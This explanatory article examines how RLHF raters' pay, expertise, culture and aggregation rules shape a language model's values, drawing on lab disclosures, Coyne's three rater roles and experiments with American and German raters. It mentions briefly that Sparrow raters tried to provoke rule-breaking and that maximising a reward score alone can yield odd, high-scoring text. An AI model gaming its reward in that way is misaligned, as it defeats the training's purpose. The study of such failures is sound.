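# Who should rate AI answers on ethical questions: how raters' pay, expertise and culture shape a model's values

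## How do human ratings shape a model's values, and who gives them today?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next word across a vast body of web text and to follow instructions. Those earlier stages do not determine which of two fluent answers is better, so RLHF uses human judgement. People called raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their comparisons, and the developer trains the language model to earn high scores from the second model. Companies also call raters annotators, labellers, tutors or data workers.

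A computer can often check the answer to a sum or a piece of code, so it hardly matters who the rater is. It can't check the answer to an ethical question in the same way. If a user asks whether to report a friend's benefit fraud, the reward for one answer over another depends on what a group of people preferred. Those people belong to the rater pool, meaning everyone whose ratings enter one training dataset. Developers can choose who is in the pool, though a model's values also come from web text and from the instructions that developers write for raters.

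### From a comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that their ageing parents want them to turn down a job abroad, and asks what to do. The developer has the model write two answers. Answer 1 encourages the user to take the job and organise care from a distance. Answer 2 advises staying. A rater reads both and records which is better. The prompt, the two answers and the recorded choice form a preference pair. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so it may not be good.

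Raters usually also record how much better the answer is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the scale to a plain choice before training, which discards most of this detail. A rater who finds answer 2 abhorrent then counts for no more than one who merely finds it the weaker of the two. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies publish about this stage of training, reports that Meta kept the extra information for its Llama 2 model. Meta's raters chose among four degrees of preference, and a stronger preference pushed the two answers' scores further apart.

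The developer next trains a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a language model that the developer has altered to output a single number, a score, for any answer. The rule that connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The probability is a logistic function of the gap between them. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If a fraction p of raters chose answer 1, the best fit is a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of that choice.

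In the last step, the language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores every answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because maximising the score alone can lead it to produce odd text that happens to score well. Raters do not have to read any of these answers, because the reward model uses their earlier preferences to predict which answers they would prefer in cases they never saw. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, objected that companies scrutinise the finished language model heavily but rarely release the reward model or test it rigorously, although the reward model encodes the values.

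Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Meta and Alibaba adopted for later models, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is how much more likely the model is to produce it than it was before DPO training. The Bradley-Terry formula still links scores to choices, so the mix of raters matters in the same way.

### What happens when raters disagree

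Changing the mix of raters can reverse which answer a model learns to prefer, even if the answers and each group's preferences stay the same. Suppose two groups rate the job-abroad question. Raters from group A prefer answer 1, taking the job, with probability 0.9, and raters from group B prefer it with probability 0.2. If 70% of the raters come from A and 30% from B, the pooled probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the score gap is ln(0.69 / 0.31) = +0.80. If the shares are reversed, the pooled probability falls to 0.41 and the gap to −0.36, so the model learns to prefer answer 2.

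| Share of group A | Share of group B | Pooled probability for answer 1 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.69 | +0.80 |
| 43% | 57% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.41 | −0.36 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.20 | −1.39 |

The pooled figure also doesn't show how divided the raters are. If every rater picked answer 1 with probability 0.69, the result would be the same +0.80 as in the 70/30 pool, where almost every rater strongly prefers one answer.

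The last training step can then turn a modest gap into near-certainty. In the idealised solution of the RLHF problem, training multiplies the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a gap of +0.80 multiplies the odds by about 3,000, and a gap of −0.36 divides them by about 38. If 30% of raters prefer an answer, the model may almost never give it.

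In real training, each pair of answers gets only one or a few ratings, and the reward model has to infer the rest from similar prompts, so it takes experiments to find out how large the effect is in a real model. But whoever recruits the raters sets the shares of A and B, knowingly or not, because the training method doesn't fix them. Recruiters can vary the raters' incentives (what they get for the work), expertise and cultural background.

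### Who supplies the ratings in 2025 and 2026

AI companies get many of their ratings through intermediaries. SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinationals, counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling in March 2026. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them (Arends, 2026, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*). Some are outsourcing firms with offices and employees, such as Sama, which supplied Meta from Nairobi until April 2026. Others are crowd platforms such as Outlier, which belongs to the data vendor Scale AI and pays independent contractors by the task.

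When a developer buys ratings, Lambert writes, it first agrees with the vendor on a long document of instructions. The vendor then delivers the ratings in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. A contract of around $500,000 is considered small. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and may use none of the data in the final model. Ordinary users also supply some ratings for free when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which they prefer, though developers do not always train on those.

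A few companies have employed raters directly. Elon Musk's xAI, which called them tutors, laid off at least 500 in September 2025, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). In an email to staff, quoted in part in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the company said it no longer needed most of its generalists. It planned to make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger. That expansion may have stalled, since *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports a hiring freeze by June 2026.

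The turn to specialists goes well beyond xAI. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives one account of why. Chatbots trained on general ratings learned to sound clever without becoming reliable, and people in the industry began to fear that progress would stall. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. So developers set out to build tests for everything else, and paid professionals to describe in detail what makes a piece of work good.

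Mercor, a San Francisco company that began as a recruitment platform, has grown fastest on this demand. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that it took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, including astronomers, psychologists and poets. In February 2026 its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said it was paying experts more than $1 million a day. By August the figure was more than $4 million a day, shared among 30,000 people, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per person a day, little more than an hour's work at Mercor's advertised average rate of $111 an hour, so for most of these people rating is a sideline or a stopgap.

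General raters earn far less. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, puts the average for all AI trainers at $31 an hour and the rate for simple tasks at $12 to $25, based on Mercor's own compilation of salary data. Mercor has an interest in the contrast, but other reports also show high pay for experts. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and experts had grown to 30% of participants on Prolific, a British crowd platform. At the low end, some labellers report earning about €3 an hour.

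Specialists also write and apply grading criteria. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) follows Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who writes cases from her own practice for a model to answer. She and other doctors grade the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that the experts have drawn up together, and the developer trains the model to earn good grades. The rubric records human judgement in a form that can apply to many answers, so a handful of people who agree on a criterion can have as much influence as thousands of separate comparisons.

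It is unclear how far this applies to ethical questions. The specialists most in demand at Mercor work in software, finance, medicine and law, which have professional standards that an expert can write into a rubric. The company has had trouble where such standards don't exist. It hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to make a model funnier, but Foody concluded that it needed people who knew how humour varies from place to place.

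Contractors still do general rating, too. Katya, a Mercor contractor in 凤凰网's feature, spent her first days writing model answers and criteria, until the client cancelled the project without warning. She then assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Among other things, she had to judge whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. On the first project, at least, her managers never told her whose model she was training.

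Outsiders can see little of how vendors choose raters. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an AI avatar interviews applicants to the specialist platforms by video and analyses their answers and speech, and Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of its applicants. Rejected applicants with doctorates complain online that they can find no pattern in who gets accepted.

### What laboratories disclose about their raters

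Chalkidis used public documents up to August 2025 to answer the same ten questions about each of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). One question was how the company hires, selects and prepares its raters, and nearly all the good answers to it come from older documents. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and from Scale AI. Just over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. OpenAI picked them partly for how well their judgements agreed with those of its own researchers. In the same year, Anthropic used workers in the United States, 68% of them white. It found them mostly through Amazon's crowd platform Mechanical Turk and did not select them for such agreement.

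So two of the field's founding datasets came from small groups that differed in country and in how they got the job. Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for current models. OpenAI published nothing further about its raters for GPT-4 or its successors. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says only that data work platforms engage and manage its workers. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but not the number of raters or their demographics, and the documents for Gemma and Qwen contain nothing on hiring.

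Chalkidis does not rule out trade secrecy as a reason for companies' silence about human feedback, but gives more weight to other explanations. Companies now use their reports to present reasoning and agent skills. They may have nothing new to report about human feedback, or they may rely on it less because models now produce many of the ratings (AI feedback). The sums that Mercor pays out suggest that human work as a whole is not shrinking, though much of that money buys prompts and rubrics. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and adds that vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to release the data.

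The largest recent exceptions are datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest, which has 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries or regions. Scale AI recruited the raters for general, scientific and programming prompts, and a second vendor, Translated, those for prompts in 13 languages other than English. Raters needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts, work experience as a software engineer for programming prompts, and fluency in the language for multilingual prompts. Scale AI set pay by project, skill and regional cost of living, while Translated guaranteed at least the local minimum wage; the paper gives no hourly rates. The raters were spread unevenly across countries. The United States, Britain and Canada supplied 85% of the raters for general prompts, while India and Egypt together supplied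 35% of those for programming.

Three to five people independently rated each pair from −3 (answer 1 is much better) to +3 (answer 2 is much better) and justified their choice in a sentence or two. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most. If those were more than two points apart, it discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. If five people rated the job-abroad question −2, −2, −2, +2 and +2, NVIDIA would drop the two +2 ratings and record a clear preference for answer 1. If only three people rated it, at −2, −2 and +2, NVIDIA would discard the pair. The dataset's very high inter-rater agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) is partly due to this filter, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

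The vendors may also have affected the ratings. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's tended to rate the two answers as about equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. They also trained reward models on the English and multilingual parts of the data. When a better but short answer competed with a worse, longer one, the English-trained model picked the better answer 60% of the time and the multilingual one 78%, although the two did equally well when both answers were short. The prompts, languages and raters all differed between the two parts, so the gap can't be attributed to the raters alone.

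The dataset offers little on ethical questions. Before rating began, NVIDIA filtered out prompts and answers with harmful or illegal content, bias or stereotypes. The guidelines then required raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and one example of a prompt to skip is a user asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal.

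## Is a rater meant to speak for the developer, for the facts or for the public?

A rater who compares the two answers to the job-abroad question could be judging which answer the developer would prefer, which gives better advice, or which a chatbot with millions of users ought to give. The screen looks the same in each case, and the written instructions often don't specify which judgment to make. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these roles extension, evidence and authority, and finds all of them in published work, usually adopted without explicit defence.

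### What each role requires

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. A good rater predicts what the designers would say. If the designers disagree with a rating, they can overrule it, because the ratings are meant to reflect their judgement.

When raters provide evidence, they tell the developer something it doesn't already know, so ignoring them would be irrational. The information may concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's beliefs, such as whether most people find a word offensive. Raters can inform a developer about a community because they are good at judging what others think, or because they belong to a representative sample, as in a poll.

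When raters have authority, they decide, and the designers have reason to follow the decision because of who made it, even if they think it mistaken. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority. A group might acquire it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. One objection is that raters answer to the developer and so can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance from them. But a law usually protects such an agency, whereas a developer can cancel a rating project at any time.

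The roles need different recruitment, wording, checks and aggregation (the rule for combining several raters' judgements into one training label). In the table below, a gold question is a test item with an answer fixed in advance.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to word the question | How to check the answers | How to aggregate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' gold questions; inter-rater agreement | Majority label |
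| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Inter-rater agreement | Majority label |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of what others think | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

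Checking whether raters agree makes sense only when they should all reach the same answer. In a poll, disagreement is part of the result, so a developer that removes dissenting raters changes the result.

The choice of label also affects what the reward model learns. Suppose 69 of 100 raters prefer answer 1. If the developer trains on all 100 choices, the best-fitting score gap is the +0.80 worked out earlier. If it records only the majority's choice, answer 1 wins every time in the training data, and a larger gap always fits that pair better. Other pairs will limit the gap in practice, but the reward model can no longer learn from this pair that 31% of raters disagreed.

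For questions of fact, the usual defence of majority labels is Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters err independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority among three raters is right 65% of the time, and the majority among 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority among 101 is right about 2% of the time. So the theorem supports majority labels on a moral question only if raters are better than chance at it, which is hard to establish without an agreed answer to check them against.

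Raters' errors are rarely independent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study in which raters compared summaries, individual raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on one subset of the data, and the most common choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If raters had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, the second figure would have been 81%, so they tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons.

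### Which roles can be combined

Raters cannot serve both as an extension of the developer and as an authority in their own right. To get raters who reproduce its designers' judgement, a developer selects them for agreement, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they differ. These steps suppress the independence that authority depends on. For example, a panel drawn by lot no longer represents the public once the developer has dismissed everyone who disagrees with its staff.

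Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because raters can't follow both the designers' idea of harm and an independent standard where the two differ. Coyne allows an exception when the designers want the model to follow the community's standard, whatever it turns out to be. Raters then need to know the community, whether or not they resemble the designers.

Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an analogy from the political philosopher David Estlund, that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries track the truth and because their members are chosen at random. A panel of the public that heard from carers and emigrants before voting on the job-abroad question might offer both evidence and authority. But a panellist who thinks the user should stay, and whose neighbours would all say go, would still have to decide whose view to report.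 Coyne accepts that nobody can specify in advance the right way to combine the two, because it depends on the reason for combining them.

### Three recruitment designs from 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT comes closest to using raters as an extension of the developer. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers themselves, then measured how often each applicant for the rating job agreed with them. They also scored applicants' own replies to sensitive prompts on a scale of 1 to 7. Because they couldn't hire by demographics for legal reasons, they asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the replies, and made the final choice subjectively.

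After hiring the raters, the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but to reverse that order in the final evaluations. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and did not claim that the researchers, the raters or OpenAI's customers were the right source of preferences.

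Even so, parts of the design don't fit extension. Asking applicants which cultural groups they can speak about makes sense only if they know things the researchers don't. And although raters were hired for agreeing with the researchers, the evaluation instructions told them to consider, in borderline cases, which answer they themselves would rather receive from a customer assistant.

The screening may not have changed the rankings much. OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them, and this group also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters. But only about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgement, so the result is weak evidence about ethical questions.

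In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic took almost the opposite approach, mostly letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges, so they spot-checked the workers' writing and not their ratings. They later found that workers agreed with researchers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

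Coyne classes this as evidence, since Anthropic chose raters who seemed thoughtful and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". But the crowd was small. When the researchers reviewed their workers, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues gave a simpler reason for leaving the terms open: they were testing a training technique and had avoided the question of how a deployed model should behave. They wrote that researchers alone should not answer that question, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might build a dataset, with wider society taking part in its decisions. That proposal is closer to a mixture of evidence and authority than anything Anthropic did in the study.

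DeepMind split the question into 23 rules before any rater saw it. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes these rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. They included bans on threats and on financial advice. The team drew on published research and consulted a legal expert to write them. A rater received one rule, tried to lead Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies.

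Coyne sees evidence here too, because whether a reply contains financial advice looks like a matter of fact. The agreement figures give this view some support. For the same conversations, raters agreed more when DeepMind asked about specific rules (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than when it asked about harm in general (0.37). But agreement stayed low for subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

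Yet DeepMind also used the methods of extension. It recruited native English speakers in Britain who had degrees, and had them practise on 5 to 10 examples with the researchers' answers and explanations. For the rating tasks, it kept data only from people who passed at least 75% of the checks the researchers had written. More importantly, the researchers had already decided what counted as bad behaviour. Coyne says of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model apply written principles, that choosing the principles is extension and applying them supplies evidence. That account fits Sparrow better. Much therefore depends on who controls the rules, because, as Glaese and colleagues recognised, their method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones.

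### Do the designers agree with each other?

Raters can extend the designers' judgement only if the designers share one, and often they don't. In early work reviewed in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers choosing among four answers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with paid raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. In OpenAI's study of summaries, where raters got detailed instructions and regular feedback, they agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on only 73%, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed.

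Sparrow's developers had the same experience. A user who wanted a boyfriend said they would like someone kind and caring, like Sparrow, and Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love and was "clearly not a male". One researcher complained that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that it hadn't, and another noticed that the reply seemed to give Sparrow itself a gender. If a rater had been asked to judge the reply as the researchers would, the right answer would have depended on how far the researchers' discussion had got. A developer that wants extension therefore has to settle its own position before it writes gold questions.

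### Diverse pools and representative pools

People who object to narrow rater pools may want either a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of relevant differences, or a representative pool, in which groups appear in roughly the same proportions as in the population.

A pool of 40 raters, about the size of InstructGPT's, can be diverse without being representative. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 40 has a 45% chance of including none of its members. A developer that wants to hear from them might recruit five, which makes the pool more diverse but gives the minority 12.5% of the ratings, over six times its share of the population. To estimate the whole population's view, the developer would then have to weight the ratings from those five by 0.16 and everyone else's by 1.12.

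Whether a representative or a diverse pool of raters is better depends on the raters' role. If they provide evidence about a community's views, the default is a representative sample. If they provide evidence about harm itself, Coyne gives more weight to diversity, because the people exposed to a harm may be the only ones who can foresee it. Even one member of a small minority is useful if they spot a problem. If the raters have the authority to decide, they must be representative, because their only claim to that authority is that they stand for everyone. They may also need to be diverse, if fairness means giving some influence to minorities too small to win a seat by numbers.

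A developer also has to ask whom the pool of raters should represent. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue that the answer depends on the situation in which people use the model, and that matching demographics isn't enough. They imagine a rater under acute stress who prefers a comforting answer about stress to a practical one. Training then treats this as a general preference for comfort, although the same person might want practical advice a month later.

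### Choosing a role, and splitting the task

Coyne chooses the rater's role according to what makes an answer right. If an answer is right regardless of what anyone believes, as with a drug dose, the developer needs evidence about the facts. If it depends on what a community believes, as with offensiveness, the developer needs evidence about those beliefs. If reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, raters could speak either for the developer (extension) or for the public (authority).

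A company has an interest in its reputation, and perhaps in its own speech, which favours treating raters as an extension of the company on matters such as tone. This also leaves no doubt about who is responsible for the result. For decisions with a large effect on the public, democratic legitimacy favours giving raters the authority to speak for the public. Coyne would use that authority to settle whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, although who won is a matter of fact.

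Few answers to ethical questions belong to only one of these categories, so Coyne recommends splitting the rating task. In the job-abroad case, the developer could set the tone itself, ask people who know about elder care whether the advice would work, and survey the user's community about what children owe their parents. A representative panel could decide whether the chatbot should recommend a choice at all.

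Sparrow offers some evidence that splitting is practical. Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same ratings, one to judge each rule separately and one to detect any violation. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the rule-by-rule classifier ranked them correctly 85% of the time, against 77% for the other. Separate ratings also let a developer change the weight of each rule later. But fixed rules have gaps. Of 566 conversations in which raters tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 contained a harm that no specific rule covered.

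Splitting the rating leaves the developer to decide how much each part should count. If the panel wants the chatbot to stay neutral and the carers think one choice is plainly better, someone has to decide whether neutrality or good advice matters more, and that may be the hardest moral question in the case. Coyne points out that a single overall rating involves the same weighting but hides it, and suggests choosing a role for that decision too.

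The test also depends on whether ethical questions have correct answers, and developers have to recruit raters even though philosophers disagree about that. Someone who thinks there is a correct answer about duties to parents will look for the people most likely to know it, perhaps moral experts, while someone who thinks there isn't one will want the developer or the public to decide.

### Does it matter who the raters are under extension?

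Coyne argues that under the extension model, concerns about diversity and representation are "simply misplaced". If raters are there only to reproduce the designers' judgement, we should expect them to resemble the designers.

This is right about the purpose of the pool, but raters never reproduce the designers' judgement completely. A rater could pass OpenAI's screen while disagreeing with the researchers on a quarter of the test items. Random disagreements would tend to cancel out over many ratings. But if a shared background biases the raters' judgements in the same direction, the reward model can learn that bias, and taking the majority label won't remove it. OpenAI's researchers warned that their contractors' beliefs and cultural backgrounds might affect value judgements. They also had only one person rate most comparisons, so they had little chance of noticing such an effect.

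Even if extension worked perfectly and raters reproduced the designers' judgments exactly, the public would still have to live with the designers' values. If a chatbot advises a user not to report a friend's benefit fraud, the advice is the same whether it reflects a crowdworker's own view or a researcher's view that the crowdworker copied faithfully. The concern about representation therefore still applies, but to the designers and whoever gave them the power to decide. Coyne acknowledges this elsewhere in the paper, warning that extension risks elitism and paternalism because it leaves decisions to an arbitrary few.

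Developers can also use raters to obscure that power. If raters supply independent evidence or hold real authority, the developer has some reason not to interfere and bears less of the responsibility for the result. A company that advertises independent human judgement while screening raters for agreement appears to share responsibility but keeps control. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", a term adapted from the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. Coyne presents it as a risk and doesn't show that any company has done it. InstructGPT is a poor example, because its researchers said plainly whose preferences they were using. Developers have disclosed so little since then that outsiders can't tell whether it happens now.

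## Does changing the raters change the model?

In the invented job-abroad example, swapping the shares of two groups of raters reversed the answer a model learned to prefer. But those two groups disagreed sharply, and real groups may differ much less. The example also left out everything else that shapes a model, such as the values it has already learned from web text and from example answers its developer chose. To measure the raters' effect, researchers have to train copies of one model on different people's ratings and compare the copies.

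### An experiment with American and German raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five prompts with a model's answers and rated every answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. That produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each dimension.

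All the prompts came from a search for gender-related questions, to keep the topic constant. One asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". An uncensored model wrote the answers and was sometimes told to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality, so raters saw answers that expressed quite different values. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

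A regression separated the effects of gender, politics, ethnicity, age and country. The table lists the statistically significant differences. To illustrate the size of each one, the last column gives the share of the first group's ratings that would fall at or above a point on the scale if half of the comparison group's ratings did.

| Group | Compared with | Dimension | Change in the odds of a higher rating | 50% becomes |
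|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

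The paper describes the first row as men rating answers "18% less toxic", which makes the difference sound larger than it is. Living in Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference on any dimension, but both are rich Western countries and all the raters came from the same platform.

The researchers then trained separate models on each group's ratings, using DPO and equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven starting models and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than models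 trained on Black raters'. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings left emotional awareness about the same.

In all three comparisons, the more critical group produced the model with the better score. Women called more answers toxic, and liberal and white raters found fewer answers emotionally aware. Perhaps critical raters mark down more of the mediocre answers, so the model learns more from their ratings. But GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for emotional awareness. If its scoring is closer to the standards of liberal and white raters, the models trained on their ratings would score higher even if conservative or Black users found them no better. Human experts agreed with 85% of its scores on 50 answers, but that doesn't show which group's standard the scores reflect. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the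 models differ than that any group's ratings improved the model.

Even the size of the difference is uncertain. Only 138 participants were Black, so the ethnic comparison uses at most 690 ratings per group for each dimension, spread at random over 1,761 answers. The two groups' models therefore learned from partly different answers as well as from different people. Repeating the training on seven starting models doesn't remove this problem, because all seven learned from the same ratings. A useful check, which none of the paper's four experiments includes, would be to split the raters at random, train a model on each half and compare the two models. If they also differed by three to five points, the demographic gaps would mean little.

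The groups also had no shared view to pass on. Inter-rater agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, so two women, for example, often disagreed. The models were also small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and two of them did no better than guessing on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### Why aggregation mattered more than demographics

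Ali and colleagues also tested different ways of combining toxicity ratings from the same raters. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same models before this training.

| Method | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
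| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. The gap was 8.4 points on the 100-point scale, about two and a half times the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings. The rating scale mattered less. Ratings on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 24.2 points and binary ratings by 19.8, a difference of 4.4 points, or 22%. The training algorithm mattered most. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points. Group relative policy optimization, which rewards answers that score above the average for their prompt, reduced it by only 2.0 points.

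Some of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from having more data. Majority vote turns about three ratings into one, and the unanimity rule discards roughly 85% of the answers. But averaging also leaves one label per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Unlike majority vote, averaging lets a strong objection affect the label even when it is outvoted. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 5, 2 and 2, the majority label is 2, but the average is 3.

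The study's design also put majority vote at a disadvantage. Three people choosing among five options often produce no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, which probably explains why majority vote did little better than using one person's rating. It should be much more stable with 30 raters or only two options. The binary scale was at a disadvantage too, because the researchers made it by converting five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, which left less data.

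So the finding that technical choices matter more than the choice of raters holds for this dataset, where the groups' ratings differed only modestly. Groups as far apart as the invented groups A and B could easily reverse it. The two kinds of choice also overlap, because the aggregation rule determines whose ratings are used. A developer that discards the ratings furthest from the rest, as NVIDIA did, moves towards the bottom of the table and removes the ratings of whichever raters were in the minority.

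The researchers could rank the methods because nearly everyone wants less toxicity. People don't agree like that on whether to report a friend's benefit fraud. For that question, keeping every rating would produce a different model than taking the majority vote, but toxicity scores can't show which model is better.

### Do opinions pass through neutral conversations?

These raters judged the same traits that the researchers later measured. It would be more worrying if a model could pick up its raters' politics from their ratings of everyday conversation, because a developer couldn't prevent this by removing political prompts.

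A small, informal experiment looked for this effect. Two researchers trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small Alibaba model, on the preferences of people in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned from about 600 preference pairs, all from conversations without a political or moral theme. The researchers compared the copies' answers to 2,556 survey questions with the answers people gave in each country.

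No copy was reliably closer to opinion in its own raters' country. The estimated advantages ranged from −0.033 to +0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. All four copies were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, including the two with Chilean and Mexican raters. The most likely reason is that the original model already leaned toward American and British opinion.

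The American copy used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks, but 19 of the 22 style features that the researchers measured showed no reliable difference. A classifier correctly identified which copy had written a text 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

This is weak evidence that opinions don't transfer. With only 600 pairs and a small model, the experiment could have missed a real effect, and both the raters and the conversations differed between countries. The result still suggests that any such effect is small compared with what the model already contains.

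### What the model already contains

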